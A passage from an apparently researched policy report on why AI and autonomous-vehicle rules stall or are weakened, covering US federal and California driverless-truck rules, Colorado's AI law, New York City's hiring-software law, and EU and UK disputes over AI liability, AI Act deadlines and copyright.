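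FMCSA has meanwhile dealt with driverless trucks one waiver at a time. Federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put warning devices on the road, which is impossible if the cab is empty. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, asked for an exemption in 2024 and sued when it was refused. It dropped the suit in October 2025 and received a temporary waiver in January 2026, which FMCSA opened to other operators and later extended to July 2026. Aurora has asked for relief lasting five years. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the agency is also preparing a broader rule on driverless trucks. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported that in October the Transportation Department was still working on how such trucks would share the highways with human drivers.

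### California's ban on heavy driverless trucks

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has regulated driverless cars since 2014. Companies need state permits in stages, first to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, and then to offer commercial service. The first rules left out vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, which amounted to a ban because companies could not operate without a permit. California became the only state to prohibit large driverless vehicles, partly because unions objected that the trucks would displace workers, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

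A cautious regulator had other reasons to begin with cars. A loaded truck can weigh 20 times as much as a car, takes longer to stop and does more damage in a crash. The DMV also had no rules for cars without a safety driver until 2018. These reasons explain the first few years better than the later years, when driverless cars were already carrying passengers in San Francisco and developers were running heavy trucks in Texas.

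The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, wanted a trained human aboard every heavy driverless vehicle. Developers wanted trucks to get permits in the same stages as cars, eventually with no driver aboard. The two sides had little room to compromise, because removing the driver is most of the commercial point of a driverless truck. Since driverless trucks stayed banned unless the DMV acted, the union could keep them off the road without winning the argument, as long as the DMV waited.

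The union also sought a law requiring a human safety operator in heavy driverless vehicles. The legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing in 2023 that the DMV already had the authority to regulate the trucks. The vetoes left the decision to the DMV, which answers to the governor, but the ban remained until the DMV acted.

The DMV published a formal proposal in April 2025, which started the one-year limit California gives its agencies to finish a rule. In April 2026 the department adopted the final rules, which open the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks. Steve Gordon, the department's director, said the rules would support the industry's growth while improving public safety and holding manufacturers accountable.

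California's delay fits the theory of opposed objections better than NHTSA's does. The camps wanted opposite outcomes, both were well organised, and the ban outlasted the practical reasons for treating trucks separately. An agency under the developers' influence would have tried to lift the ban sooner. But no official is on the public record saying that conflict caused the delay, and a governor who wanted the trucks was able to end the wait without the union's consent. Like Washington's legislature on facial recognition, the DMV chose a side on whether to require a human driver instead of compromising.

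On August 5, 2026, the California Teamsters sued the DMV and several other state agencies, arguing that the administration had adopted the rules improperly and that they posed "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs. The union asked the court to stop the DMV from enforcing the rules. If it wins, the ban could return while the state starts over under a new governor, who takes office in January 2027. Congress could settle the matter first by giving FMCSA the power to override state rules on driverless trucks.

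## Colorado's AI law and New York City's hiring law

A legislature can pass a law on AI and still change very little. Colorado's 2024 law on AI in important decisions never took effect. The attorney general wrote no rules under it, and the legislature postponed and then replaced it. New York City finished the rules for its 2021 law on hiring software about three months after the law was due to apply, but they defined the software so narrowly that most employers could conclude the law did not apply to them.

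### What Colorado's 2024 law required

Colorado's law was the first broad state AI law. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, a decision about someone's job, schooling, loan, housing, insurance, healthcare, legal services or public services. It placed duties on *developers*, the companies that build such systems, and *deployers*, the companies that use them. If a hospital bought software to rank applicants for nursing jobs, the software firm was the developer and the hospital was the deployer.

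Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined this as unlawful differential treatment "or impact" on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The word "impact" meant that the law also covered a tool that doesn't use race but still rejects Black applicants more often, for example because it gives weight to their postcodes.

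Developers had to document their systems' limits and risks for the companies that bought them. Those companies, called deployers, had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's effects at least once a year and tell people when they were using such a system. Anyone turned down had the right to learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these duties. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

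Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law on May 17, 2024, but warned that it could hold back the state's technology industry. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado's AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges*, he asked legislators to refine the law's key definitions and revisit its compliance duties before its February 2026 effective date.

### The task force

The legislature gave that job to a task force, which it created by converting an older one on facial recognition (Colorado General Assembly (2024)). Its 26 members included legislators, business representatives, academics and consumer advocates. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the law's main sponsor, chaired it. Margot Kaminski, whose study explained why companies had little reason to compromise in the federal privacy talks, was also a member.

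The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. It heard from TechNet, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce on one side, and from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Consumer Reports on the other. Its members split the same way, into an industry bloc and a public interest bloc, and found little to agree on (Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*). Industry thought the law was too rigid and vague, while consumer advocates thought it did not go far enough (Baker Donelson's *The Colorado AI Act Shuffle*). The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions on the advocates' side, had testified against the bill in 2024, and its witness later joined the task force.

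The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes by how hard they would be to agree on. Only "a handful of relatively minor" ones already had general support. On others, the two sides agreed that there was a problem but not on how to fix it. The disputed issues included which decisions should count as consequential, what developers should tell deployers, and when deployers should assess their systems.

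Some changes could be settled only as part of a larger bargain. For example, how broad a definition of algorithmic discrimination each side would accept depended on what companies would have to do about it and how the state would enforce those requirements.

On the hardest issues, the members disagreed even about whether to change the law. They were divided over whether to keep the duty of care or replace it with "more or less stringent obligations", and whether to "retain, minimize, or expand" the small business exemption. They also disagreed about how large a part a system must play in a decision before the law applies, the right to appeal, protection for trade secrets, and whether companies should get a chance to correct a violation before the attorney general acts.

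These objections were strictly opposed, since each side wanted to move the same text in its own direction. The task force said that "because of these disagreements" it could make no substantive recommendations on these issues. No federal agency in the truck, drone or driverless car cases was so direct in giving conflict as its reason. But the task force could only advise, so its statement explains why the legislature got no agreed text but does not by itself explain what the legislature did next.

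### Two failed rewrites and a new date

Objections usually stall a rule before it is adopted. Colorado had already passed its law, and the strict version would take effect on February 1, 2026 unless the legislature acted. Deadlock should therefore have favoured the advocates, as it did in Illinois, where business groups could not find a majority to weaken the biometric privacy law.

At first it did. In late April 2025, nine days before the end of the session, Rodriguez introduced SB 318, which would have dropped the duty of care, widened the exemptions and delayed much of the law. Neither camp was satisfied, and a committee shelved the bill a week later at his request. Polis and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had joined other Democratic leaders in asking for a delay until January 2027. A last attempt to add a delay to an unrelated bill also failed, and the session ended with the law intact.

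Polis then called a special session for August, mainly to close a state budget shortfall, and put the AI law on its agenda. Legislators introduced competing bills. Rodriguez's would have replaced the law with a shorter set of disclosure duties, but it also would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination, so a person who won a case could collect the full amount from either. A compromise seemed close until technology companies objected to the liability terms. Rodriguez then reduced his bill to a single change, a new start date of June 30, 2026, and it passed.

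Delay was the only change both camps could accept. The advocates kept every duty in the law, and the companies had another five months before they had to comply. Until then, companies could keep using the same systems under general discrimination law, so each month of delay benefited them. The delay also gave them reason to hope for another postponement.

Conflict between the two camps explains this episode better than industry influence alone. If companies had firmly controlled the legislature, they would have got the repeal or rewrite they wanted in May or August, but they got neither. The governor's doubts certainly helped them, since he put the law back on the agenda. But he could not choose the text, and the two camps could not agree on one.

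### The lawsuit and the replacement

On April 9, 2026, less than three months before the new date, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser. Its six constitutional claims included one that the law forced developers to abandon "objective truth-seeking" in favour of the state's views on racial justice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit on April 24, arguing that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The Trump administration had been campaigning against state AI laws since December 2025, when an executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination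 Law*.

On the day the Justice Department joined the case, Weiser and the plaintiffs asked the court to pause enforcement. They wrote in the motion that because legislators were trying to amend the law, he "does not intend to promulgate rules" until the session ended, and would not enforce the law until the rules were finished (Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*). The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted the pause three days later. The order protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

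The stated reason for the missing rules was a pending bill. Conflict was an indirect cause, since the bill was pending only because the two camps had failed to agree on the text in 2025. The 2024 law had made rules optional and set no date for them, so Weiser broke no duty by waiting.

On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Rodriguez sponsored it too, and its supporters included Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican who had sat on the task force. It settles most of the points on which the task force had reported firm disagreement. The terms in the table come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

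| Point of firm disagreement in 2025 | What the 2026 law does |
|---|---|
| How large a part the system must play | Covers systems that "materially influence" a decision: the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Duty of care | Drops it. Existing discrimination law still applies, and courts divide the fault between developer and deployer |
| Small business exemption | Has none, but the most costly duties are gone |
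| Chance to correct a violation | Gives 60 days, except for knowing or repeated violations |
| Trade secrets | Lets a company withhold them if it tells the consumer that it has done so |
| Right to appeal | Gives a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Rules and start date | Orders the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect |

The law mostly favours companies, which no longer have to assess their systems for discrimination or run a programme to manage the risk. It settles the dispute over joint liability that wrecked the August deal, largely on the developers' terms. A developer is liable only for uses it intended or marketed, and only for its own share of the fault. But developers can't use contracts to pass the cost of their own discrimination on to customers, which protects the smaller businesses that buy their software.

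Consumers lost the duty meant to prevent discrimination but kept rights that apply afterwards. A person turned down for a flat must get a plain explanation within 30 days, including the part the system played, and may correct wrong data and ask for a human to look again. The sponsors called this "an appropriate balance" in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The new law is a clear retreat from the 2024 law as written, but if it takes effect on time, it will give Coloradans more protection than they had in the two years after 2024, when no new protections were in force.

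### The attorney general's draft rules

This time the office moved quickly. Weiser filed proposed rules on August 11, 2026, less than three months after the signing, and took comments until a hearing on October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rulemaking also covers a new law on chatbots. The obvious explanation for the faster pace is the deadline in the statute, though it also helped that legislators had stopped rewriting the text.

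Both camps attacked the revised draft on the day of the hearing. The sharpest dispute is over when a system counts as having influenced a decision. Suppose a bank's software gives a loan applicant a low score, and the loan officer sees the score, reads the file and refuses the loan. Under the draft, the score is presumed to have influenced the refusal because it concerned the applicant, the officer saw it and the outcome matched it. The bank can rebut this presumption, for example with evidence that the officer independently reviewed substantial information.

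Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the test confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool triggers the presumption, so companies have less reason to pay for careful reviewers. The objection has some merit, but only the bank knows how its officer used the score. If the applicant or the state had to prove influence from the start, a company could avoid most of the law by saying that a human made the decision.

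The Chamber also objected to having to name each source of a person's data, such as a particular data broker, because it thought naming categories of sources would be enough. It asked that no one have to comply with the rules until at least twelve months after publication. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer would not bind a future attorney general. Technology and banking groups made similar requests at the hearing (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

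EPIC, the privacy group that sued over drones, commented jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. They called the draft a positive step, but EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of its rules "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

These objections conflict as plainly as those of 2025 did, but a stalemate would now have a different effect. The duties in the 2026 law start on January 1, 2027 whether or not the rules are ready, so companies would face them with less guidance. Businesses therefore have a reason to want the rules finished, even while they ask for a later date. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to start on time, on the same day as California's finished rules on automated decisions. Colorado has enacted its law, but nobody has to meet the duties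 in it until then.

### New York City's law on hiring software

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and it became law that December without the mayor's signature. It covers *automated employment decision tools*, which are software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates living in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

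The audit compares how often the tool picks people from different groups. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate of 30 percent divided by the men's 40 percent gives an *impact ratio* of 0.75. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though anyone suing under other laws could use that ratio as evidence. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

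New York City's law was to apply from January 1, 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to write the detailed rules. It published its first draft only in late September 2022, which left about three months for comments, revisions and compliance. The timetable was therefore at risk before anyone had objected.

Employers and software vendors asked who counted as an independent auditor and whether a vendor could use one audit for all its customers. They also objected more broadly that the requirement came too early. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Workday, argued that independent audits were not feasible because the auditing profession had no agreed standards. Civil rights groups, including the New York Civil Liberties Union, thought the draft was too weak, particularly because its definition of a covered tool would exclude most employers.

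In December 2022 the agency postponed enforcement until April 15, 2023 and scheduled a second hearing, citing the "high volume" of comments. It adopted the final rules in April and postponed enforcement again, to July 5. The agency did not say that the comments conflicted. The whole delay was about six months, and the late first draft caused a good part of it, so conflict among the comments had at most a modest effect on the timing.

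It may have had more effect on the content. Under New York City's final rules, a tool counts as substantially assisting or replacing human judgment only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a human's. The law applies if a company counts a software score for 40 percent and an interview and a work sample for 30 percent each, but not if it counts the score for 30 percent and the other two for 35 percent each. A company that shows recruiters the score without using a formula can say that the score never carried the most weight.

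The agency's first draft, written before the public hearings, already contained most of this test. After the comments, the agency narrowed the test slightly by dropping tools used to "modify" a human conclusion, but it widened another definition to include more kinds of computing technique. So these changes did not all help employers. The Council had also started the narrowing itself when it chose the words "substantially assist or replace".

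Advocates blamed lobbying for weakening New York City's hiring law. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in May 2023 that Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, considered the law watered down, while business groups called it impractical. An agency facing both objections might well adopt a rule that rarely applies, since it can tell one side that it has acted and the other that little will change. But an agency that favoured employers would do the same, so we can't tell from the rule's text which happened.

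### How many employers complied

The best count comes from *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, in which 155 students checked 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that their use falls outside the definition. The law does not require them to record or explain that decision, so outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have stopped using them or found a reason not to publish.

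Interviews help answer the question that the count leaves open. For *Auditing Work*, also from 2024, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the new audits. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They also found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who was qualified to audit. The sample is small, and auditors would profit from a wider law. Still, their conclusion about the definition fits the student survey, and the wording of the rule supports it more strongly.

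A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement. The city agency responsible acted mostly on complaints, and it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Few candidates could have complained, because people who get no notice usually do not know that software was used. Those who tried might not have got through, because three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the right agency. The agency also checked the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

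The gap between 1 and 17 matters because the city could have pursued these problems even under its own narrow definition. The narrow definition and the weak enforcement also reinforce each other. An agency that expects few employers to be covered has little reason to look for violations, and without investigations, courts have no chance to decide how far the definition reaches.

Employers gained most from the result, especially those that could describe their software as one factor among several. Vendors also gained, since they could tell customers that the law probably did not apply to them. Employers that paid for audits and published them fared worst, because they took on the cost and the legal risk while their competitors published nothing. Almost no employers give job applicants the notice they are entitled to.

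## European disputes over liability, high-risk AI and copyright

In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposal on who pays when AI causes harm. Nine months later it proposed postponing some of the main duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, before they took effect. During the same period Britain was considering whether to let companies train AI on copyrighted work without permission, and it has still not decided. In all three cases companies wanted more freedom and their critics wanted stricter rules, but this disagreement affected the outcome much more in some cases than in others.

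### A proposal to make harm easier to prove

In most European countries, a person who sues over someone else's carelessness must prove that the other side was at fault and that the fault caused a loss. When AI is involved, much of the evidence is on a company's computers, and even an expert may be unable to explain why a system produced a particular result. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to address these problems. A directive is an EU law that member states carry out through their own laws. This one would have changed only how a person could prove a case, leaving national rules on fault and damages as they were.

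Suppose a recruiter's software turns down a job applicant because its developer trained it on bad data. The applicant would first ask the developer for its records. If the developer refused and the claim was plausible, a court could order it to hand them over, because the AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk. If the developer ignored the order, the court would presume that the developer had broken its duty to use suitable data. The applicant would still have to prove that the software's decision caused the loss, but would only need to show that the bad data was reasonably likely to have led to that decision. The developer would then have to prove otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, courts would have presumed this link between the fault and the decision only if they found it excessively difficult to prove.

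BEUC, which represents national consumer organisations in Brussels, thought the proposal too weak because victims would usually still have to prove fault. It wanted companies to carry the burden of proof instead. Industry associations objected for the opposite reason, seeing the directive as an unnecessary extra layer of law, and some asked the Commission in early 2025 to withdraw it. Industry representatives told ITPro that dropping it could "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation" (*The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*).

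National governments said less in public, since they discuss most proposals in closed working groups. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, said that several governments shared its concerns. Their doubts grew after the EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to cover software. Axel Voss, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI liability proposal, also worried that the two would overlap, but thought the product rules left enough gaps to justify continuing with the proposal, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In July 2024 the Commission updated its text to match the finished AI Act and to put more responsibility on companies that use AI.

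### "No foreseeable agreement"

The European Commission announced the withdrawal in an annex to its *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), dated February 11. The annex lists 37 proposals that the Commission intended to withdraw within six months, with a reason for each. For the AI Liability Directive, the reason was "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach.

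The Commission used this phrase for 22 of the 37 proposals, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that conflict killed the AI liability proposal. For seven of the 22, the Commission explained that the proposal was blocked, and for others that it expected no agreement between the Parliament and the Council. It wrote nothing so specific about AI liability, and the sentence it added is identical to the one it used for a proposal on patents.

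There had also been little time for a deadlock. Voss had begun work on the text only that month, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews, and neither the Parliament nor the governments had adopted a position. The Commission was therefore predicting that they would fail to agree, and it may have been right, since the directive needed majorities in both bodies. But it left more than 120 other proposals pending in the same document, so it could have let the Parliament try. Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake".

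In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must give reasons when it withdraws a proposal and, if challenged in court, support them with evidence. Nobody challenged this forecast in court, and the Commission formally withdrew the directive later in 2025.

American pressure is a rival explanation. US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at the AI summit in Paris on the day the Commission adopted its programme. His speech came too late to have shaped the programme, although American objections were already well known. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allows that US opposition may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

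A change in the Commission's own priorities is a more likely explanation. A new team of commissioners took office in December 2024 and wanted fewer and simpler rules. Their programme promised a "Bolder, Simpler, Faster Union" and labelled eight of its 45 new initiatives as simplification. If the Commission had lost enthusiasm for the directive, it had good reason to be pessimistic about its chances.

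The fallback was ordinary national law, which lets companies sell and use AI and leaves victims to prove fault in the usual way. The law firm Reed Smith argues in *The EU legislative machine pulls back* that national law should suffice together with the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. Under that directive, a person who sues a manufacturer must prove a defect but not fault, and courts can order disclosure. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover a lost job or a refused loan, and it mostly reaches manufacturers rather than the companies that use their products, so it would not help the job applicant in the example. Employers and lenders that use AI gained the most from the withdrawal, along with the developers of the systems they use.

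### High-risk duties without standards

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on developers of two groups of high-risk systems. *Stand-alone* systems are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions or policing. *Embedded* systems are parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Developers of both must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The systems must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act doesn't define.

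Technical standards were supposed to fill such gaps. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted gets a legal presumption that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed the date, and the first draft did not go out for public comment until October 2025. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

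A company could have complied without the standards, because they are voluntary and most stand-alone systems do not need an outside inspection. But it would have had to work out its own tests and hope the authorities accepted them, which is harder for a small firm than for a large one. The missing standards were a good reason to give companies more time, but the Commission could instead have written substitute specifications, which the Act allows when standards are late.

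In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. More than 50 consumer and civil rights groups urged the Commission to refuse. A Commission spokesman told reporters at the time that there would be no pause.

### The postponement and who won it

The Commission proposed a postponement on November 19, 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under its plan, the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards or other guidance were ready, or twelve months after for embedded systems. Even without that confirmation, the duties would have started at the end of 2027, or in August 2028 for embedded systems.

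The Parliament and the Council removed the link to the standards. They made the latest possible dates in the Commission's plan the only dates and adopted them in June 2026, according to Leaseurope, the European association of leasing companies. The amending regulation took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the first duties would have started. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* lists the other dates that changed.

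| Provision | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for embedded high-risk systems | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| National schemes for testing AI under supervision | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
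| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | December 2, 2026 |

The two camps wanted opposite things, but legislators still reached an agreement. Without one, the duties would have started on August 2, 2026, and the groups that opposed a delay would have won. The companies needed a majority for a new law, and they got one in about eight months, which is quick for the EU. Colorado's companies had also needed a new law, but they got only a postponement because the legislature couldn't agree on anything else, whereas the companies in Brussels had asked for a postponement.

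They had wanted a two-year delay but received 16 months for stand-alone systems, and the package also added the ban on intimate images. Because the dates are fixed, the duties will start even if the standards are late again. The duties will not start sooner if the standards are finished early, so legislators gave companies more time than the shortage of standards required.

The delay also exempts more systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is mostly exempt from them until its developer changes the design significantly. Hiring software sold in 2027 may therefore remain exempt for years, although public authorities must make their systems comply by 2030.

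Industry influence is not the whole explanation, because there was a real shortage of standards, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives it as part of the reasoning for the change. But the shortage is hard to separate from industry influence, because standards committees work by consensus and companies supply many of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half the members of the AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. Nobody has shown that they worked slowly on purpose, but companies benefited from a delay that their employees could influence.

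### Britain's four options on copyright

Developers train AI on billions of texts, images and recordings, which normally involves copying them. British law requires a licence for that copying unless an exception applies. The existing exception for *data mining*, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government asked for views on four options. It preferred a new exception that would let developers copy anything they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out. The EU already had a similar rule.

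The consultation closed in February 2025 with 11,520 responses, which two UK government documents count differently. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement, covers only the roughly 10,100 people and organisations that used the online form. *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also includes preferences that officials took from about 1,400 emails.

| Option | Online responses | Including emails |
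|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Broad exception with no opt-out | 0.5% | Lowest of the four |
| 3. Exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |

Most responses came from creators and the businesses that own their work, and more than 3,000 were based on templates that campaigners had circulated. Musicians, writers and photographers also greatly outnumber AI developers. The percentages therefore do not measure public opinion, and the reasons each side gave are more useful.

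### Why the opt-out pleased so few people

Creators objected that the exception would let developers use their work without payment to build products that compete with them. They also doubted that opting out would work. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents several groups of artists and writers, called it "impossible" for people with many works.

Several AI developers opposed the same option as too strict, arguing that if opting out was easy, so many owners would do it that the exception would make little difference. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured a broad exception. Google supported a modified opt-out, and techUK, the technology trade association, said some of its members saw the option as the "minimum bar necessary" to compete with other countries.

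The dispute was hard to settle by adjusting the details. Suppose a photographer blocks AI companies' software from her own website, but a magazine that has licensed one of her pictures posts it on a site with no block. Many creators wanted her opt-out to cover the picture wherever it appeared, while many developers wanted it to apply only to the site where she had set the block, and only at the moment they collected the data. OpenAI warned that if opt-outs also applied after collection, it would have to check its data again before every training run.

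A stronger opt-out would have answered the photographer's objection but made the exception less useful to OpenAI, and a weaker one would have done the reverse. Sony Music argued that without a working opt-out, option 3 was the same as option 2. The government could move the proposal toward either camp but couldn't find a version that both preferred to no change. Some organisations saw option 3 as a workable compromise. RELX, which publishes journals and sells data analysis, thought it could "bridge the gap" with the right safeguards, but few other respondents had interests on both sides.

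### What the required reports settled

While the government was considering the responses, the dispute spread to Parliament. The House of Lords repeatedly tried to add protections for creators to a data bill, and the House of Commons removed them. The two houses eventually agreed that the government would publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI by March 18, 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*. The bill became law in June 2025 without a deadline for a decision on copyright.

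The government published both documents on the last permitted day. It wrote that the opt-out exception was no longer its preferred way forward and that it would not pursue the broad exception for now. It also decided not to intervene in licensing deals between AI companies and copyright owners, and not to change how the law treats models trained abroad. The one change it proposed was to remove the special copyright protection that Britain has given since 1988 to works that a computer generates without a human author.

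The main question stayed open, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons called the result *A masterclass in can-kicking*. The government had rejected its own compromise but had not adopted the stronger copyright law that most respondents wanted, including a legal duty on developers to disclose their training data. It suggested a narrower exception for scientific research might work but wanted more evidence first. It planned to develop voluntary good practice on disclosure.

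One reason the UK government gave was that "there is no consensus on how these objectives should be achieved". This is as direct as the statement by Colorado's task force, and it came from a body that can propose legislation. The government also cited thin evidence on how copyright affects AI development, unsettled lawsuits in the United States and the EU, and a growing market for licences. Its economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offers only an illustration of the likely costs and benefits.

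Little had changed by the autumn. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, Edward Phelan asked Parliament for a legal duty of disclosure. The government replied in August that it needed to do further work and would change copyright law only if it was confident that the changes were workable. In an October letter in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs a parliamentary committee on culture and technology, asked a minister which department was now responsible for the subject. She also asked when the government would start the consultation it had planned for that summer on *digital replicas*, AI copies of a person's voice or face.

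### Who gains while Britain waits

On paper, Britain's existing law, which stays in force if the government does nothing, requires commercial developers to get permission before copying protected work in the country. This helps owners who can sell licences. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39 percent of its members had already licensed material to AI companies or were discussing it. Creators who had feared the proposed opt-out were relieved to keep the existing law.

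But copyright law applies where the copying takes place, and the large developers told the government that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London held that an imported image generator was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, since there was no evidence that the model contained them. An appeal is pending. For now, large companies can train abroad and sell the result in Britain, so the fallback is close to permissive for them. The restrictions are more likely to affect small British developers, which often adapt existing models at home and can less easily move the work abroad. Individual artists are also at a disadvantage, because without disclosure they may never learn that someone used their work.

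Britain's consultation fits the mechanism best of the three cases. Creators and AI companies attacked the same option for opposite reasons, and the government cited their disagreement when it dropped the option. Creators did not get the disclosure duty and AI companies did not get an exception, so probably neither side simply won. Thin evidence explains the retreat less well, because the government had no better evidence when it named a preference in December 2024, before the hostile reception and the defeats in the Lords.

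The AI Liability Directive is a weaker example of opposing objections leading to inaction. The objections did conflict, and the Commission officially cited disagreement when it dropped the proposal. But it did so before the Parliament and the governments had tried to agree, and after its own enthusiasm for new rules had faded. The postponement of the AI Act's duties is not an example, because legislators made a decision that one camp wanted and the other opposed.

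## California's rules on automated decisions

Colorado's legislature postponed and then replaced its AI law after companies and consumer advocates failed to agree on changes. In California the same two groups fought over similar rules, but the state finished them in September 2025, more than three years after the legal deadline. One possible reason California finished is that its voters had ordered the rules and created an independent agency to write them. Another is that the agency gave way to companies on most of the disputed points. The agency estimates that the final rules on automated decisions apply to about one in ten of the businesses that the first proposal would have covered.

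### Two ballot initiatives

In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law, called an *initiative*, to a public vote. If it passes, the legislature can't change it without another public vote, unless the initiative itself allows changes. Companies that expect to lose such a vote have a reason to accept an ordinary law instead, because they can later lobby the legislature to amend it.

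In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, financed a privacy ballot initiative. That March the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a data-mining firm, had misused the personal data of tens of millions of people. In June the initiative's sponsors withdrew it and the legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act, according to the California Court of Appeal's *California Privacy Protection Agency v. The Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024). The Act let people find out what data a company held about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. The threat of a public vote was the kind of penalty Kaminski found missing from the federal privacy talks.

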